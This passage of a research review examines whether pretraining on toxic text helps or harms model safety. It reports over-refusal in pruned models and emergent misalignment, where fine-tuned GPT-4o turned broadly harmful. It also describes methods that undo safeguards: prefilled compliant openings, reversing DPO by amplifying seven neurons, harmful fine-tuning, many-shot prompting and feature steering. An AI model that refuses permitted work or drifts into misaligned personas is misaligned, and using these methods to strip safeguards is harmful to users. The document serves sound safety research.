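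Training on harmless data had more mixed effects. It did not restore the missing biology, but it made the image models less safe, as expected if they built unsafe pictures from safe parts and had become better at drawing. It left the behavior of Tice and colleagues' models about the same, whether good or bad, but weakened refusals in Maini and colleagues' models, where the harmless data was school mathematics. Tendencies learned in pretraining may therefore withstand further training better than refusals learned afterwards, which would be a reason to care about pretraining data even where filtering can't remove a tendency completely.

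Some of the apparent difference between knowledge and tendencies may come from how researchers measure them. A knowledge test measures whether a model can give the right answer, and a model whose training data didn't cover the subject can only guess. A test of tendencies measures what a model does in a given situation, so the result depends heavily on the situation. For example, the same image model produced 1% unsafe images with ordinary prompts and 18% with adversarial ones.

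*Deep Ignorance* also reports fine-tuning attacks on versions of Maini and colleagues' models. Those pretrained on filtered text were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between the two kinds of filtering, but Maini and colleagues' models had a quarter as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and their filter covered a much wider range of content than one technical subject.

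## Does knowing what is toxic help a model avoid it?

A model that knows what an insult is might be expected to find it easier to avoid insulting people. The case for keeping toxic text in pretraining depends on this idea, and written out in full it has four premises:

1. Training on toxic text gives a model a better concept of toxicity.
2. A better concept gives later training something to act on.
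3. Later training uses the concept to suppress toxic output.
4. The suppression lasts when people attack the model or train it further.

Exposure to toxic text probably improves a model's concept of toxicity a little, since filtered models identify toxicity slightly less well and probes work slightly better on models trained with 4chan text. It is less certain that a better concept gives training more to act on. The evidence for this is mainly Li and colleagues' steering and DPO results, and nobody has shown that lower entanglement explains those results. The other two premises concern what post-training does inside a model. The most informative experiments on them used ordinary finished models, so they test the reasoning but not the effect of adding toxic text to pretraining.

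### Deleting the habit and keeping the knowledge

If a model avoids harm because it understands harm, then damaging its understanding should make it behave worse, and the two abilities should be hard to pull apart. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by deleting small sets of weights (another word for parameters) from three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their method has four steps:

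1. They disabled the model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero.
3. They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and answers, and protected the ones that mattered most there.
4. They set the remaining high-scoring weights to zero.

The estimate for the harmful answers comes from a simple formula:

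score(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

*L* is the loss on a harmful answer, and ∂*L*/∂*W* is how fast that loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score, so a strongly negative score means the weight helps the model write the harmful answer.

The researchers deleted only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. They then tested the models, starting each answer with compliant words to get past most refusals. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. Another language model used a 1-to-5 scale to grade explanations of why a request was harmful.

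| Test | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

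Harmful answers almost disappeared after the selected weights were deleted, and the models could still explain fairly well what was wrong with a request. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which weights are deleted. Removing weights selected using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, so the result is relevant to toxic language as well as dangerous instructions.

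Pruning weakened the Llama model's recognition of harm more than Orgad and colleagues suggest when they describe it as largely preserved. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 84%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing. Both pruned models also became very cautious. They refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful unless the researchers supplied an opening for the response, and Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. This caution also accounts for part of the drop in harmful answers. On a separate set of requests, with an opening supplied and refusals disabled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, a large but not near-total reduction.

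Orgad and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting the weights that mattered most for understanding harm. When they deleted Qwen 14B's weights for explaining harm, its score for harmful answers rose from 0.17 to 0.51, which suggests that some of the same weights had helped prevent those answers. When they deleted its weights for recognising harm, the model classified every harmful request as harmless, yet its score for harmful answers fell from 0.17 to 0.07. The model also refused fewer direct requests (81%, down from 100%) and lost some general ability, so the deletion affected more than recognition. In Llama, deleting the explanation weights made the model incoherent on harmful subjects, and the researchers found no way to remove recognition without ruining the model. Knowledge of harm and restraint are therefore not fully independent, but a model can lose much of one without losing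 the other.

Weights for refusing also mattered for understanding. When the researchers removed Qwen's refusals with an older, cruder method that deletes about 2,600 times as many weights, the model's explanations of why requests were harmful became absurd. It said that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and that building a network of hijacked computers was harmful because it costs a lot.

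### What safety training changes

The separation between harmful output and general ability seems to develop mostly during post-training. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most five percentage points on trivia questions. The largest reduction was 47.5% for the Llama base model and 92.2% for the post-trained version.

They traced the change more closely in OLMo-3-7B because its developer publishes models from each stage of training. This model is a later, larger relative of the Olmo-1B design that Li and colleagues used. The largest possible cut was 37% in the base model, 82% after SFT and 98% after DPO. With refusals disabled, the largest possible cut was 38.5% after SFT and 83% after DPO. So deletion after SFT worked mostly by making the model refuse more, while after DPO it also damaged the model's ability to produce the answer.

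This is some of the better evidence that post-training does more than teach a model to refuse, but it is observational. Each stage adds more training as well as safety data, and no one has trained matched models with and without the safety data to see which matters. The evidence also doesn't show that DPO uses what the model has learned about harm. The weights that mattered most for producing, refusing, explaining and recognising harmful content hardly overlapped, with any two sets sharing less than 4% of their combined weights.

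### How much of its moral knowledge does a model use?

A model could represent a lot about right and wrong and still base its refusals on a few simple cues. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined this in four open models, with the most detailed experiment on OLMo-3-7B.

The study first located directions for moral content by comparing the model's activations on morally loaded and neutral text from three datasets. These directions formed during pretraining. Their cosine similarity with their fully trained form was 0.87 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and DPO and reinforcement learning left them there. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the base model, so post-training built most of it.

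The next experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one not. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the other just before the answer begins, and measured how far this shifted the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. Copying only the part of the activations that lay along moral directions showed how much of each shift depended on moral content.

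| Moral directions copied | Share of the shift in moral judgement | Share of the shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgement kept using more of the moral content as more became available, while refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single direction that represents harm produced 33% of the shift in refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on whether the model represents a request as harmful, and on little else it represents about morality. Removing refusal barely affected the model's moral judgement, which was 75% accurate with refusal and 73% without it.

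The sample is small, and the study gives a confidence interval for only one version of the gap between judgement and refusal. That interval runs from −7 to 39 percentage points, so it includes zero. The levelling-off appeared again in a second batch of 19 pairs, which is more reassuring.

The bigger problem is that the result doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions accounted for 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in judgement, and removing refusal lowered the model's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%. Qwen2.5-7B fell between Llama and OLMo, and the evidence on the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is only correlational. Llama also refused nine out of ten clearly ill-intentioned requests, while OLMo refused about 17% of the worst ones. Models may refuse more reliably when refusal uses more of what they have learned. This is only a hint, because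 the two models differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that knowledge can help when a model is trained to use it.

Both studies weaken the case that knowing what is toxic helps a model avoid it. A model could learn an excellent concept of toxicity from 4chan, but post-training could still teach it to avoid toxic text by relying on something much cruder. If so, a better concept would make the model a better content moderator without making its own writing less toxic. Developers may have to deliberately train models to apply what they know to their own writing, as Li, Tang and colleagues did when they taught a model to judge its text as it wrote.

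Still, if a model can lose most of its ability to give harmful answers but keep most of its knowledge of harm, developers may be able to train it on toxic text without leaving it prone to produce such text. Orgad and colleagues' models had all learned from web text before the deletion, so their experiment can't show how much harmful text a model needs to acquire that knowledge.

Plato and John Milton both assumed that a person can study wrongdoing without practising it. In Plato's *Republic* (book III, 409), Socrates says that a good judge should learn about injustice late in life, by observing it in other people and not from having it in his own soul. In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton refused to praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that had never faced temptation, and argued that books are a fairly safe way to learn about vice. A base model, however, learns to produce what it reads.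 Each insult in the corpus trains it to write that insult, so a model trained on 4chan is less like Plato's judge than like someone who has spent years posting there. A developer could get closer to what Plato describes by letting the model read toxic passages as context without training it to predict them, as Rathi and Radford did with medical terms in one of their experiments.

### What DPO leaves in place

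Even if training suppresses toxic output, the suppression may not last. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers an influential explanation of why. It examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, before and after DPO.

Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the model's running representation of the text:

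layer's contribution = Σ *mᵢvᵢ*

Here *vᵢ* is the vector of neuron *i* and *mᵢ* is how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity and looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these vectors made swearwords more likely, and others made words such as "idiots" and "disgrace" more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on a set of especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

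The researchers then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Small adjustments spread across the earlier layers had shifted the representation so that it activated the toxic neurons less often. To undo this, Lee and colleagues made seven of those neurons ten times more sensitive to their input. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and perplexity on ordinary text didn't rise. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

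*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) corrects part of this account. The team studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model without DPO, they set the activity of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to the level it had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

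The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of them pushed the representation less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more, so most of the changes cancelled out, leaving a net reduction. Some of the neurons that helped have vectors that point away from toxicity, and these became more active.

Lee and colleagues were therefore wrong about how much a few neurons matter, but right that DPO changes little. Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' vectors were almost identical before and after training. Further training might easily disturb a suppression made of many small adjustments, though neither group measured how often that happens. Lee and colleagues reversed DPO with a deliberate edit, which requires access to the weights and knowledge of what to change.

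Deleting weights seems to hold up somewhat better under harmless training. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions, the score for harmful answers reached 0.30 in the original Llama and 0.04 in the pruned one. The advantage was much smaller in the largest Qwen model, where the scores were 0.22 and 0.15. It also shrank when the models were deliberately fine-tuned on 30 harmful examples, which brought back much of the harmful output, although the restored answers were often less useful to an attacker. The pruned Llama also began to comply with harmful requests without any further training when the researchers filled its prompt with 16 or more examples of an assistant doing so.

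None of these experiments compared models with different pretraining data. Li and colleagues did not report training their detoxified 4chan models any further, so it is unknown whether those models would return to producing toxic text more or less easily than the clean one.

### The toxic persona

Models can also relapse after training unrelated to toxic language. Training on bad advice in a single field made Tice and colleagues' models misbehave more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

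To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, and it found 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the original model along each one to see which caused misbehaviour.

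The strongest feature was one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it activates most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other strongest features related to sarcasm.

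Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on wrong advice then strengthens an unpleasant persona, because such a persona is likely to give wrong advice, and the model also adopts the rest of its behaviour. If they are right, toxic text in pretraining contributes to the later relapse.

This is still a hypothesis, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to confirm. The team found similar features in four open models, then searched a million web pages for the pages that activated them most. These pages often featured villains, domination and coercive control, and many came from blogs, opinion posts and fan sites about fictional characters. Some features responded to sarcasm on any subject. A filter aimed at insults and slurs would probably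 miss much of this text.

The researchers next fine-tuned models on text of this kind. Human-written pages, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, made at most 4.6% of a model's answers misaligned, and the model with that rate was incoherent about a third of the time. Questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages made up to 10.4% of answers misaligned, with far less incoherence. Similar material based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model. So the content of the pages mattered, but only when it was written as an assistant's answers. One explanation Vetter and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

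The direct test would have been to pretrain a model without the pages, but they could not afford to do that, and they had no access to the models' real training data. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that no pretraining corpus they tried consistently prevented emergent misalignment. But they filtered and added text about AI systems, not human villains.

Other researchers doubt that a bad persona fully explains emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests the model may be partly forgetting its safety training, as networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Forgetting can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful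 fine-tuning also damages the model's whole range of personas, leaving them poorer and harder to tell apart. If that is right, pushing the assistant away from one bad persona may not fully repair the model.

### Can people use the same direction to do harm?

A serious objection to adding toxic text is that, if it gives toxicity a cleaner direction in the model's activations, anyone who can edit those activations can steer the model toward toxicity as well as away from it. Vetter and colleagues made Google's Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time by steering a single feature, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning they tried. Training against toxic text may not remove the danger, since steering could also reverse the protection in Coalson and colleagues' IF-Guide model.

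But a clear direction also makes a relapse easier to notice and reverse. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on their test of misbehaviour. The model began to misbehave when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so the feature gave an early warning. Across all the models they compared, the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

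The misalignment was also easy to reverse. A copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code returned almost to normal after 35 training steps on secure code, which used fewer than 150 examples. The same number of steps on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The misalignment was recent and shallow, and Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds may be harder to fix.

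Steering is also less symmetrical than the reply requires. Vetter and colleagues used it to reduce misalignment in misaligned models to rates as low as 1%, but the features that were best at causing misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably correct it. Strengthening a feature that the harmful training had weakened, such as one for polite expressions of uncertainty, sometimes worked better. Deleting weights has a similar limit. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting a small set of weights before the harmful fine-tuning, and the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour. But deleting the weights behind harmful answers did much less to prevent emergent misalignment.

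The strength of the reply therefore depends on who controls the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can check the toxic persona feature after every training run and refuse to release the model if the feature has become more active. Once people can download the weights, the developer can no longer run those checks, and anyone who wants a toxic model can use the same feature to make one.

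## What do developers do with toxic text, and why?

Developers usually remove pornography from their training data, but they differ in how they handle insults and hatred, and many publish little about what they did.

### From word lists to Llama 2

Early language models such as Google's BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, and their makers did not filter for harmful content, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports. Filters became common once developers began training on web pages. To filter C4, a dataset of web pages, Google researchers used the list of obscenities that Longpre and colleagues later tested. Such a list ignores how a word is used. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal in one collection of historical newspapers.

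Other developers used other tools. According to Arnett and colleagues, DeepMind used Google SafeSearch for Gopher, which mainly catches pornography. Google used Perspective to label part of the corpus for PaLM 2, much as Korbak and colleagues labeled text with good and bad markers. The developers of Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo models, trained separate classifiers for hate and for sexual content. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose makers still used lists of terms and a blocklist of websites to remove profane text.

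Meta's researchers wrote in *Llama 2* (2023) that they had left some sites full of personal information out of the pretraining data but had done no further filtering. They wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would erase some groups from the data. They also believed that a model pretrained on less filtered text needs fewer examples in safety training.

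That last reason is also at issue in the later dispute over Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment. Meta's researchers wrote that they had observed the effect, but gave no numbers for it. The three studies they cited, by Welbl, Korbak, Xu and their colleagues, didn't measure how many safety examples a model needs. The Welbl and Xu studies are better evidence for the worry about erasing groups.

There was also little toxic text to keep. A classifier trained on ToxiGen gave about 0.2% of the documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The researchers scored each line and averaged the results, so one toxic line would hardly have raised the score of a long, otherwise harmless page. The true share may therefore be higher.

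The Llama 2 base models wrote toxic text 21% to 26% of the time when prompted with ToxiGen. Meta's researchers speculated that the models did no better than others because the pretraining data was only lightly filtered. The comparison can't settle this, because Falcon's developers did filter web pages, and its smaller version scored 15% but its larger version scored 23%. Meta warned against deploying the Llama 2 base models without substantial safety training.

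Meta changed its approach slightly with Llama 3. Arnett and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models whose developers removed pages from blocklisted websites. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta also detected toxic text without removing it and later used that information in its safety work.

### What developers disclose now

Developers commonly block websites with a lot of adult or toxic content, but the practice is not standardised, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Four recent documents about models that anyone can download show how much practice varies. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model from Swiss public institutions, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The other two, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)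 and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), come from companies.

| Model | What the developer removed | Treatment of non-sexual abuse | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | The documents that scored highest for toxicity | The main target of the filter | 5% in each of nine languages |
| *Olmo 3* | Websites on a blocklist for spam and adult content | No toxicity classifier in the main description | No separate figure |
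| gpt-oss, from OpenAI | "Harmful content", especially dangerous biological knowledge | Not mentioned in the account of pretraining | Not given |
| Beam, from Reflection AI | Sexual content and personal data | Not mentioned in the account of safety filtering | Not given |

The Apertus team gives the clearest rule and has published its classifiers so that others can check them. But the rule removes a fixed 5% of each language's pages, regardless of how toxic that language's pages are overall. If hate and violence make up only 0.2% to 0.3% of web pages, as Mendu and colleagues estimated for English, most of the discarded pages probably contain neither. The Apertus team also trained its classifiers partly on a dataset of labelled passages from old books and newspapers. Arnett and colleagues made that dataset because classifiers trained on web text did badly on historical text, and classifiers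 trained on historical text may also do badly on web text.

The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then looked for the mixture that made small trial models do best on a set of standard tasks. So the amount of abuse in the final corpus depends partly on which topics and quality levels help with those tasks, and the team didn't have to choose that amount directly.

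OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that it had built for GPT-4o. This shows that it had filtered the data of at least one closed model for dangerous knowledge, but not whether it had also filtered insults. Reflection AI plans to add filters for individual harms. For now it relies heavily on post-training, and reports that in its own tests Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

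Leaving abuse in the corpus differs from Li and colleagues' experiment in both the amount of toxic text and its share of the data. Beam trained on about 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text. If 0.2% to 0.3% of that was hateful or violent, that comes to 17 to 25 billion tokens, roughly ten times as much as the 4chan text in Li and colleagues' best model, but at least 30 times smaller as a share of the English web text. Beam's other filters may have removed much of it. Li and colleagues didn't separate the effects of amount and share, so their results don't predict how leaving such text in would affect a model of this size.

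Less is public about closed models. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of models up to 2024 found ten whose reports mention no filtering for harm, including GPT-4, Grok-2 and an early version of Claude. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter. The developers of the other eight may have filtered their data without reporting it. Google wrote only that it had filtered Gemini's data according to its own policies. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes filters hard to compare.

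### Legal duties and privacy

Developers have to remove some material whatever its effect on the model. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, for example, is a crime in most countries. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recounts that the web images used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, included some. The developer filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0, and people who wanted to make pornography found that version of little use. The report on the next model, SDXL, gave no details about adult images in the model's training data, and pornographic use rose sharply. Changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may explain part of this pattern.

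Developers also edit corpora to protect privacy. The *Apertus* team replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers so that the model could not memorise them. Privacy gives developers no reason to remove ordinary insults.

### Models that anyone can download

Arnett and colleagues argue that safety for open models has to start with the training data, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without a content filter. Their corpus is public-domain text in several languages, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Such text is scarce, and a strict filter would discard much of it.

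They therefore grade each passage from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, such as racial bias and violence. They keep mildly toxic passages in the corpus with a content warning, and rewrite the worst before putting them back. This combines two treatments that did fairly well in later experiments, but the grades are based on very few human judgements. The researchers graded 15 passages by hand, used them to choose and instruct a language model, and then had it grade two million.

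Other documents also recommend filtering data for open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls curating training data a state-of-the-art way to keep a model benign after people modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. That argument concerns dangerous knowledge and is weaker when applied to rudeness.

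Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but that filtering to reduce toxicity or to change how a model responds to harmful requests does not. Their conclusion about toxic language is plausible but has hardly been tested. They cite Maini and colleagues, who measured compliance with harmful requests, and Li and colleagues, who did not report trying to undo their detoxification with further training. Even the protection against relearning a science may be cheap to overcome, since thousands of fine-tuning steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

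The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reaches a similar view. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided its writing. It describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, and more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It also lists several difficulties: filtering a huge corpus is expensive, classifiers make mistakes and carry cultural biases, and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another.

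Casper helped to write the *International AI Safety Report* and Bengio co-wrote Casper's paper, so the report's support for Casper and colleagues is not independent. Bengio and colleagues focus on dangers from the most advanced systems, so they say little about abusive language. They make no recommendation on whether to filter it.

### The censorship objection

A tool that removes hateful text from a corpus can also remove political dissent. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, because their methods work equally well no matter who decides what counts as harmful. They count it as misuse when a government or company uses these methods to violate internationally recognised human rights, or to serve the interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users.

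Their main evidence on pretraining comes from China, where AI companies filter out politically problematic information and compile lists of banned keywords, according to a 2024 report in the *Financial Times*. Censorship can also affect the models of developers who censor nothing. Western models have failed to provide information when people questioned them in simplified Chinese, apparently because state censors had already screened so much of the available text in that script.

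Ball and Hackemann don't want researchers to stop. They also rate pretraining filters as the hardest of the common methods to misuse, because a censor needs control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power. A hidden instruction to a finished chatbot is far easier to change. But filtering has the most thorough effect, because a model that never read about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later.

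The objection is stronger against better classifiers than against old word lists, which any censor could write without help from safety research. A classifier that recognises polite hatred has to judge the view a passage expresses, and with different training examples it could pick out criticism of a government. The evidence on dangerous knowledge makes this more worrying, because it suggests that filters are better at keeping a model ignorant of specific facts than at keeping it polite. They may therefore work better for a censor who wants to hide a massacre than for a developer who wants to prevent insults. Publishing the classifier and the amount of text removed, as the Apertus team did, lets outsiders look for misuse, though it doesn't prevent it.

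### Matching the corpus to the use

A developer who releases a base model without safety training has the strongest reason to filter toxic text from the pretraining data. The developer cannot count on users to add a respectful instruction or steer the model, so how the model behaves without either matters, and filtering improves that behaviour most reliably. A filter would protect people who come across abuse by accident, but it would not stop someone from fine-tuning the model to produce it. The developer also has to check whose dialects and topics the filter removes.

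The base model's toxicity matters much less when a company trains an assistant for safety and runs it on its own servers. The company can leave in the small amount of abuse found in ordinary web pages and rely on later training. The experiments support adding explanations and refusals more strongly than adding more raw abuse. If the company plans to use steering or DPO, Li and colleagues' results justify a trial with added toxic text.

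Unlike a public base model, a moderation classifier doesn't have to write text, so developers have good reason to include many kinds of abusive text in its pretraining data instead of filtering them out. Fine-tuning on labelled examples makes up for much of what a filter removes, but perhaps not for the hardest cases, such as those in DynaHate.

Pretraining a separate large model for each use would be expensive. It would be cheaper to pretrain one model on filtered text, keep the discarded documents, and train a copy of the model on them before fine-tuning it for moderation. Longpre and colleagues didn't test whether this later training on toxic text would restore what the model lost through filtering.
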